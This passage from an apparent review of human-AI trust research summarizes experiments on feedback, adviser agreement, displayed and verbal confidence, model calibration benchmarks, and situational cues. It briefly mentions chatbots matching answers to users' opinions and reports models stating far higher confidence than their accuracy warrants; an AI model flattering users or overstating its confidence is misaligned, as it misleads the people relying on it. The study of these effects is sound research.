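| 3 (conversation groups) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (conversation groups) | No | 38% | 48% |

A bad record made the adviser much less persuasive when people received feedback, but made no clear difference when they didn't (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. The third removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 people to the conditions. About half had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line recommendation. Feedback had a similar effect on the second group. With feedback, they accepted the recommendation 25% of the time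 after a good record and 6% after a bad one, compared with 19% and 16% without it.

Switching was less common in the third experiment because the last question was one that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence, rather than one they had felt unsure about, as in the first two. Even so, 48% of those who had talked to a consistently wrong adviser without feedback abandoned a correct answer on its advice.

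Participants without feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the second experiment, they said that the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt very sure about, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 83% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. They often rejected false arguments, but this didn't make them more wary of the adviser on questions they felt less sure about.

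The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. In the first disagreement, 83% of participants switched to the AI's answer, while 50% switched to a human adviser's. In the final conversation, 90% switched if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to count as evidence that their record mattered.

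Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser starts high and falls as people see evidence of error. This fits the high initial expectations that Kelly and colleagues found. But the AI may have persuaded people for reasons other than trust. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and its arguments may have been better.

An adviser that is always wrong and argues for its errors as persuasively as it can is also unlike an ordinary chatbot. The mixed adviser is more like one, but the evidence from it is weaker. In the first experiment, switching rates were 95% for the helpful adviser and 80% for the mixed one. This difference was not statistically significant, although participants' confidence did move further towards the helpful adviser's answers.

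### Using agreement instead of feedback

People who never learn the right answers can still notice how often a system agrees with them. Jones and colleagues discuss earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), which found that people could tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback because they gained trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them.

Whether this works depends on how often the person is right. Suppose that a person answers a share *a* of two-choice questions correctly, that an adviser answers a share *r* correctly, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

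*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

The table compares a good adviser with a poor one.

| The person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

People who know a subject well, and so need advice least, can identify the better adviser just by seeing which one agrees with them more often. People whose answers are no better than chance learn nothing from this comparison, and people with a common misconception will prefer the worse adviser.

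Jones and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants could not judge an adviser by how often the adviser agreed with them. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, with high confidence in all four answers. The helpful adviser agreed with the two correct answers, and the unhelpful adviser agreed with the two incorrect ones. Without feedback, both seemed to agree half the time, so participants could tell which adviser they had only from the quality of the arguments.

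The experiments are therefore a hard test. They support the claim that people need feedback when they can't judge advice from their own knowledge, but not the broader claim that people never learn about an adviser without feedback. A user who asks a chatbot about their own profession will catch some of its errors. But what they learn about its reliability may not apply to other subjects, since the chatbot may be better or worse at them.

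Agreement misleads in a different way when the chatbot's errors are related to the user's. If a chatbot repeats a popular misconception that the user also holds, they will agree on it with great confidence, and the formula no longer applies. A chatbot that tends to match its answers to the user's opinion will also agree often, regardless of its accuracy.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of a trivia tournament, includes cases in which agreement misled people. The tournament teamed 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and gave a final one. Overall, teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, slightly better than the 78% they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

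Teams that were wrong at first almost always used a correct AI answer when they had one. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because the questions were open-ended and had many possible wrong answers. Two unrelated sources would seldom make the same mistake, so a match usually suggests that the answer is right. The figure covers only cases in which the match was misleading. Showing bias would also require knowing how often teams were right to side with the AI that agreed with them.

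### Deciding before seeing the answer

On other questions in the tournament, an AI teammate could answer by itself, and a wrong answer would shut out the whole team. Players could mute the AI before the question began, but to do this well, they needed to predict where it would fail without seeing its answer.

The players at first knew only the AIs' invented nicknames, but they could see when each AI answered and whether it was right. They muted their AIs up to 30% more on topics that were hard for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. Gor and colleagues estimate that these teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance.

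Teams were less good at choosing when to mute the AI. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, after the AI had cost the team points. The other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in rounds of 20. A team could lose patience with an AI after one striking mistake. In one game, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and the AI answered "Willy Wonka". The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. A person might well have made the same guess from that clue, but it looked absurd once the team knew the answer.

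These results are more encouraging than those of Jones and colleagues, but the conditions were much more favourable. The players were experts who got plenty of feedback, and the announced theme of each round gave them a ready-made situational cue. The tournament also used questions selected for known weaknesses of AI or people, so differences between topics were probably easier to notice than in everyday use. The scores for muting rely on estimates of what would have happened if a team had chosen differently.

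### Does understanding a chatbot make people check it?

If people can't learn from feedback, knowing more about the system might help them decide what to check. In their cover-letter experiment, Rismani and colleagues expected people who learned how the writing assistant works to accept fewer of its faulty suggestions and submit better letters. As the first section described, learning this did not improve people's checking, and they submitted letters with more errors. They also tended to accept a higher share of the faulty suggestions, and found the assistant easier to use.

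The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much, but the experiment can't establish that, for the reasons given earlier. In the pilot, only 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. The researchers also chose participants who knew little about such assistants, so the result may not apply to regular users.

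Spelling mistakes are an unusual test of a user's mental model of an assistant, because a careful writer can spot them without knowing where the assistant tends to fail. That knowledge should matter more for errors that can't be spotted just by reading, such as an invented reference, because the user has to decide what to look up.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with plausible but false answers from chatbots. It separates three things that studies often combine: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. A user may suspect an error and still not check, or check and fail to find it. Of the 18 studies it summarizes, only two examined suspicion and six examined checking. The rest looked only at reliance, so their results don't distinguish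 a user who never doubted an answer from one who doubted it, checked, and found nothing wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of suspicion. One is the answer itself, for example when it contradicts something the user knows. The other is the kind of content, which, unlike the first, requires the user to have a mental model of failure. For example, a user who has learned that chatbots are unreliable about citations or company policies checks those even when they look fine.

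None of the reviewed studies compared different kinds of content. A study that used only medical questions, for instance, couldn't show whether people were more careful with those than with other questions. To find out, researchers could plant equally subtle errors at the same rate in a chatbot's medical advice and its travel tips, and record which answers people look up.

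## What do people make of the confidence a system displays?

A user who can't tell which of a chatbot's answers to check could start with those for which the system displays the least confidence. Displayed confidence comes with the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for feedback, but they still have to decide what it means. Most people start by assuming that a system is more likely to be right when it displays more confidence.

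Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how people's reading of displayed confidence affects their reliance on an AI. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction. They then chose whether to use their own prediction or an AI's, which only half of them could see before choosing. Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it is right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated.

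When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it chose the AI's prediction more often than those who couldn't. This was true even when they had to choose without knowing what the AI had predicted. Between 50% and 80%, the display made little difference. Participants without the display received feedback after each case but relied on the AI about equally often at every level of confidence, so they don't seem to have worked out which cases were hard for the AI.

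The display did not make people's final predictions significantly more accurate, because they had no better option when the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right in 75% of cases and the participants, on their own, in 65%. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI at every level of its confidence. If, say, the AI were right in 55% of its least confident cases and the person in 52%, the person should still accept the AI's prediction, so knowing that it is weak would not help. A confidence display can improve team performance only if the user has a better option in low-confidence cases, such as knowledge the system lacks or a way to check the prediction.

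### Following confidence that misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what people do when the confidence a system displays is often misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering a puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, with an Italian phrase meaning the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time.

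In eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was high when its advice was right and low when it was wrong. In seven this was reversed, and in the other five its confidence was moderate. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the first group and by 2 points on the second. They tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and to keep a wrong answer when the AI had the right one but was only slightly confident.

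Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles calibrated and the seven miscalibrated, but calibration usually describes many cases together. A system that is highly confident in ten answers and right about eight of them may be perfectly calibrated, yet this study would count the other two as miscalibrated. The 20 points therefore measure how much people gain when confidence is high on right answers and low on wrong ones, not how much they would gain from a calibrated system.

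The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and each always had the same advice, so the eight may have been easier to improve on. The study is more convincing about the default reading. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label was almost useless as a guide, but participants followed it anyway. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence matched the advice made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 compared with 2.09).

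### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

A warning might help people correct for miscalibrated confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. They practised on ten photos and then did 30 more without feedback.

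In the first experiment, participants got no feedback during practice either. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI described its confidence correctly. Most thought it was about right, which is unsurprising because they had only their own guesses to compare it with.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also gave feedback after each practice photo and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. The table shows the results for the 30 photos that followed. Its overreliance and underreliance columns give the rates that the researchers call misuse and disuse.

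| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
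| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters of the participants in the two miscalibrated groups could say what was wrong with the AI's confidence, but they didn't use this knowledge well. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so their accuracy stayed about the same. Those with the underconfident AI did not change significantly on any of these measures.

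Participants lost trust in the AI's answers, even though the answers were as accurate as ever. They seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence figures as a sign that the system itself was bad. Adding ten points to the underconfident AI's figures, or subtracting ten from the overconfident AI's, would have roughly corrected them on average.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Li and colleagues explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took the example literally would have subtracted too much from the AI's stated confidence. But the example for the underconfident AI exaggerated the gap just as much in the other direction, and should have made people rely on that AI more. Perhaps they took "unconfident" as a criticism. The researchers also ran the two experiments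 one after the other, without randomly assigning people between them, so the effect of the warning is less certain than the differences within each experiment.

### Learning to reread confidence

People may need more than ten practice photos to learn how reliable a system's confidence is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. They earned a cent for each correct judgment.

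The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so watching them closely could not help. The AI was right in half the trials, so giving the same judgment every time could not help either. Participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four such mappings. The table gives the midpoint of the AI's confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, and the share of trials that participants judged correctly.

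| Mapping | AI's confidence when right | AI's confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the mapping could have judged 97% of the trials correctly, and participants came fairly close in the first three conditions. With the overconfident AI, they mistook 62% of its wrong answers for right ones in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

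The reversed mapping was much harder. Participants started below chance because the obvious reading of confidence gives the wrong answer. The group improved, but 44% of its members still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Li and Steyvers class these people as non-learners. Fewer than 15% of participants in the other conditions were non-learners.

### A model of how people read confidence

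To describe how people interpret the AI's confidence, Li and Steyvers use log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Their model has two parameters for each person:

log odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of stated confidence

Perceived accuracy is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. Baseline trust raises or lowers this belief at every level of stated confidence, and sensitivity determines how much the belief changes with that confidence. Someone with a baseline trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 1 believes the AI is exactly as likely to be right as it says. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 ignores the stated confidence, and someone with a negative sensitivity thinks the AI is less likely to be right when its stated confidence is higher.

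Participants started with an average baseline trust of 0.60 and an average sensitivity of 0.69. At a stated confidence of 50%, the second term is 0, so the log odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60, a probability of about 65%. At 90%, they are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.12, or about 89%. The table applies the same calculation to other confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
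|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average starting belief that the AI is right | 29% | 50% | 65% | 77% | 89% |

The average participant therefore began by taking high confidence almost at face value, but expected the AI to be right much more often than it reported when its confidence was low. When the AI reported 30% confidence, the average participant still thought it was as likely to be right as wrong. This fits the high expectations of AI that Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia study. However, starting sensitivities varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.8), so many participants will have interpreted confidence differently at first.

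### How feedback changes the reading

After each trial, the model updates both parameters with a version of the delta rule. Here the prediction error is the outcome minus the perceived accuracy, and the updates are:

new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × prediction error

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + learning rate × prediction error × log odds of stated confidence

Suppose a participant with the average starting values sees the AI fail at 90% confidence. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. If both learning rates are set to 0.2 for illustration, baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.30. The participant now reads 90% as about 75%. They also read 10% as about 44%, up from 29%, because the confident failure has made the AI's confidence seem less informative, whether it is high or low.

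The next table shows how much each parameter would change after other outcomes, again starting from the average values.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Change in baseline trust | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| 90% | Wrong | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| 50% | Wrong | −0.13 | 0 |
| 10% | Right | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| 10% | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.13 |

A failure at 10% confidence makes the participant trust the AI slightly less but pay more attention to its confidence. A failure at 50% affects only baseline trust. With the overconfident AI, most failures came at around 50% and most successes at around 90%, so we would expect baseline trust to fall and sensitivity to confidence to rise. Li and Steyvers estimate that baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident AI. Sensitivity reached 2.7 to 2.9 in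 the standard, overconfident and underconfident conditions, and fell to −1.2 in the reversed condition.

These numbers are easier to interpret as a cutoff, the stated confidence at which a participant thinks the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong. The cutoff started at about 30%. With the overconfident AI, it rose to about 66% by the end, compared with a best cutoff of 75%. With the underconfident AI, it ended at about 29%, compared with a best cutoff of 25%. Participants with the underconfident AI therefore started with roughly the right cutoff, and their judgments improved mainly because they came to distinguish more sharply between confidence above and below it.

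That sharper distinction may come partly from people applying a rule more consistently, not only from a change in belief. Participants gave only yes-or-no judgments, and the model assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will judge it right 80% of the time. But someone who wants to earn the cent should judge it right every time.

The model also allows each person's learning rate to differ between the AI's right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, people changed their baseline trust faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). Li and Steyvers interpret this as a rapid loss of trust after confident mistakes. But in that condition the AI usually gave a confidence near 50% when it was wrong, so participants saw few confident mistakes.

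In the reversed condition, the people who learned the mapping ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so on average they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. The learners' sensitivity changed much faster, especially when the AI was wrong (learning rate 0.50, versus 0.015 for the non-learners). Only about 50 people were in this condition, so the 44% is a rough estimate. A display that worked this way would be perverse, but the result shows how strongly people expect confidence and accuracy to go together.

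### Why learning may be harder outside the laboratory

The experiment made confidence unusually easy to learn from. It was the only usable cue, so participants had no other cue to distract them and could not confuse the AI's reliability with their own view of the answer. Feedback was immediate. The AI was also wrong exactly half the time, so participants had many more failures to learn from than people usually see at work.

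The AI's confidence was also far more informative than most systems' confidence. Even the standard mapping was not calibrated in the usual sense. When the AI using it displayed 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, because its confidence was hardly ever above 50% when it was wrong. Participants could do well by finding a single cutoff, without learning the difference between 70% and 90%. That difference matters when a wrong decision loses much more than a right one gains.

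The results are therefore compatible with those of Li, Yang and colleagues, whose participants failed to correct for a ten-point error. Those participants had their own opinion of each photo, saw a much smaller range of confidence, and received feedback on only ten cases. People can learn to reinterpret a system's confidence, but designers should not count on users to do it after a short introduction.

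### When the confidence is in words

Chatbots often answer without giving a percentage, so people have to infer how reliable an answer is from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these inferences with the models' internal confidence, the normally hidden probability that a model assigns to its own answer being right. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. In all, 301 people each read the models' explanations of 40 answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

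In the first experiment, participants read the explanations as the models normally wrote them. They greatly overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

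In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants believed the answers least when the model wrote that it was "not sure" and most when it wrote that it was "sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in those with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

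Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where it already did, such as those where the model's confidence was low and its answer included "I am not sure". In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that accurate wording would help people judge single answers. It is weaker evidence about longer use, because no participant worked with an assistant whose wording was accurate throughout. Everyone saw a mixture in which "I am sure" was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, and anyone who noticed this might have begun to ignore such phrases.

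Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve when the wording matched. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. As in the income study, knowing that an answer was doubtful was little use to people who didn't have a better one. It might have been more useful if they could have looked the answer up.

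Words are also vaguer than numbers. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. They chose verbal labels because people find percentages hard to interpret, but users then have to guess where "moderately confident" begins. Labels may still be better for learning, because a user who gets feedback will see more cases at each of three levels than at each point on a scale of 0 to 100.

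### How well current models' confidence tracks accuracy

People's default reading of displayed confidence is safe if high confidence does mean high accuracy. Whether it does for current language models depends on the model and the task.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions called for mental arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were about facts the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)². A perfect score is 0. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time scores 0.1875.

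Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. It was one of the most recent Google models in the test, so newer models are not always better in this respect. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of that advantage may come from answering more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

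Other tests have found the opposite problem, overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated and used more of the confidence scale.

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence hardly varies, which is a bigger problem for users than its average error of 16 points, since they could learn to subtract that. In the part of the audit with buried evidence, the model stated a confidence of 90% or more for 118 of its 123 answers, and about 22 of those were wrong. Of the five answers with lower confidence, four were wrong. A user who checked only those five would catch four of about 26 errors.

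Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found confidence that was much further from the actual success rate but more useful for choosing between cases. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the average stated probability was 62%, but the model settled only nine (10%).

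| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

When a conjecture the model settled was compared with one it did not, the settled conjecture had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The probabilities were much too high to take at face value, but a mathematician who used them to decide which conjectures to try first would do better than by choosing at random. In Li and Steyvers's model, someone who read these figures correctly would have very low baseline trust and positive sensitivity.

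The evidence for this ordering is thin, since it rests on nine successes, five of them from two groups of closely related problems. The design also makes overconfidence look worse than it might be elsewhere, because a model that picks the problems it rates as solvable will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Predicting success before trying a problem is also different from judging an answer already produced.

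Stated confidence can be more accurate when a model is judging finished work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points on average. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence, the difference was under one point. Most of the other models were badly overconfident at that level, where users are least likely to check the work.

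Good calibration would still leave users with a lot of checking to do. In most of the studies reviewed in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence on factual questions was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. The paper gives the example of a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right ones, and the user would get fewer than 400 of every 1,000 answers.

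In Li and Steyvers's experiment, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one more than 99% of the time in every condition except the reversed one. A current model's confidence is a much noisier signal, so people would need many more than 50 cases with feedback to learn equally well how far to trust it. If they use several models, they would have to learn this separately for each one.

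## What do situational cues add to displayed confidence?

People rarely see a confidence score on its own. A driver who checks a car's confidence gauge can also see the fog, and someone who reads that a chatbot is 90% sure also knows what the question was about. These situational cues can be useful even when the score is well calibrated, because a calibrated score only has to match the system's accuracy on average.

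### How a calibrated score can mislead

Suppose a driver assistance system displays 90% confidence in all weather. It is right in 95% of cases in clear weather and 70% in fog, and one case in five occurs in fog. Overall, it is right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of cases, so its score is perfectly calibrated. But the score is five points too low in clear weather and 20 points too high in fog.

Suppose also that the stakes match those in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game. Accepting a right output gains 4, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and doing the task oneself gains 0.

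| Weather | Share of cases | Displayed confidence | System is right | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 90% | 95% | +3.0 |
| Fog | 20% | 90% | 70% | −2.0 |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 90% | +2.0 |

A driver who always accepts earns 2.0 per case. A driver who takes over in fog earns 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4. The gauge always shows the same number, so it can't help anyone find this better strategy.

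In general, a cue adds information when accuracy still varies with the cue among cases that have the same displayed confidence. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *s* is what the driver can see of the situation, the condition is

P(right | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(right | *c*)

where the vertical bar means "given".

A cue can meet this condition and still be useless for the decision. If the system were right in 85% of foggy cases and about 91% of clear ones, the score of 90% would still be calibrated and the fog would still be informative. But both figures are above the 80% threshold, so the driver should accept in all weather. The cue is useful only if it moves the chance of success across the threshold. If gains and losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the driver should accept even at the original 70% in fog.

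Similarly, a gauge adds information when it reflects a condition the driver can't see, such as the radar's temperature. Each source is useful to the extent that it covers what the other leaves out.

Drivers who combine situational cues with displayed confidence also need to know what the score already includes. Suppose the driver in the example buys a better car, which displays 85% in fog and is right 85% of the time there. If the driver still subtracts 20 points for fog, as the old car required, the fog is counted twice. The driver arrives at 65% and takes over, although accepting would have gained 1 per case on average.

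### Making the score right in each situation

The developers could fix the score in the fog example. If the system displayed 95% in clear weather and 70% in fog, a driver who took over whenever the score was below 80% would earn 2.4 without considering the weather. The example is therefore an argument against scores that are calibrated only overall, not against displayed confidence in general.

Developers can calibrate a score for each situation if the system can detect the situation and they have recorded enough outcomes in it. Estimating an accuracy of about 70% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 cases. If one case in five is foggy, developers need about 1,600 cases to get 320 in fog, which is manageable. But ten yes-or-no features, such as fog, darkness and roadworks, can combine in 1,024 ways. Collecting 320 cases of each combination would take over 300,000 cases, and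 far more if some combinations are rare, so developers have to choose a few situations they think matter.

A score calibrated across all foggy cases can also hide differences between kinds of fog. Suppose half of the foggy cases involve thin fog, where the system is right 85% of the time, and half involve thick fog, where it is right 55% of the time. The system displays 70% for both. A driver who accepts in thin fog and takes over in thick fog earns 2.5 per case, slightly more than the 2.4 from following the gauge. Further calibration could remove this gap too, but only if the system can measure the fog's thickness.

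Some cues will always be unavailable to the system, such as an unrecorded change in medication that only the doctor knows about. Developers also can't calibrate a confidence score for situations they have never thought of or tested.

A program can at least search for situations in which a system errs. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this with a model that predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict whether the first would be right. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, for example about age and then about working hours. Cases with the same answers end up in the same group, and the researchers calculated how often the income model was right in each group.

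The results show how hard the search can be. The tree had 517 nodes, or about 259 groups if every question has two answers, yet it predicted the income model's mistakes with only 66% accuracy on data where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained the tree on the same people as the income model. That model was correct for 90% of them but only 80% of new people, so its mistakes on familiar cases may not be a good guide to its mistakes on new ones.

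### Two numbers that usually agree

Behzad and colleagues then tested whether people benefit more from this information or from an ordinary confidence score. Their 272 participants judged the incomes of 40 people after ten practice cases, and learned after each case whether they had been right. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw the income model's prediction, either by itself or with information about how reliable it was.

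| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| The prediction only | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The gain was small, since anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. The researchers also collected the data on people without AI separately, so those participants might have differed in other ways. The comparison among the four groups with AI is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

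The displays changed which predictions people accepted. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight mistakes came with a figure below 80%, a useful warning, and the other four came with a figure above 80%, which was misleading. The next table compares the odds of accepting the AI's prediction with the displays to the odds among people who saw only the prediction.

| Case | With the AI's confidence | With its accuracy for similar people |
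|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| AI wrong, displayed figure low | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| AI wrong, displayed figure high | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Both displays helped people reject the AI's mistakes when the figure shown was low, but made them more likely to accept its mistakes when the figure was high. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence did. Their tests don't support this, because the differences between the two groups when the AI was wrong were not statistically significant.

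The study also couldn't have shown which source contains better information. The researchers picked cases in which the two figures were always on the same side of 80%, so neither figure ever indicated an error that the other didn't. To compare the sources, they would have needed cases like the foggy ones, where confidence was high but the record in similar cases was poor.

Participants also did not see a situational cue in the usual sense. The display gave the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals" without explaining what they had in common. The researchers considered showing the path through the decision tree but decided it would overwhelm people. Someone who learns that an AI does badly on, say, self-employed people can apply that rule later without any display, whereas seeing "68%" tells them about only one case. The experiment therefore compares two ways of producing a number, and suggests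 that people respond to both in much the same way.

### Seeing what the advice left out

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) comes closer to a real comparison. In the study, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

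The map always showed the rain and other conditions. In half of the missions, students also saw a graph of the adviser's calculation, with a symbol for every condition it included. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the graph had no symbol for it, the adviser had left the rain out. Sometimes the graph had the symbol, but the adviser had miscalculated the condition's effect. These errors were a useful but imperfect cue that the advice was wrong, because the adviser also made errors in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, where they didn't affect its choice.

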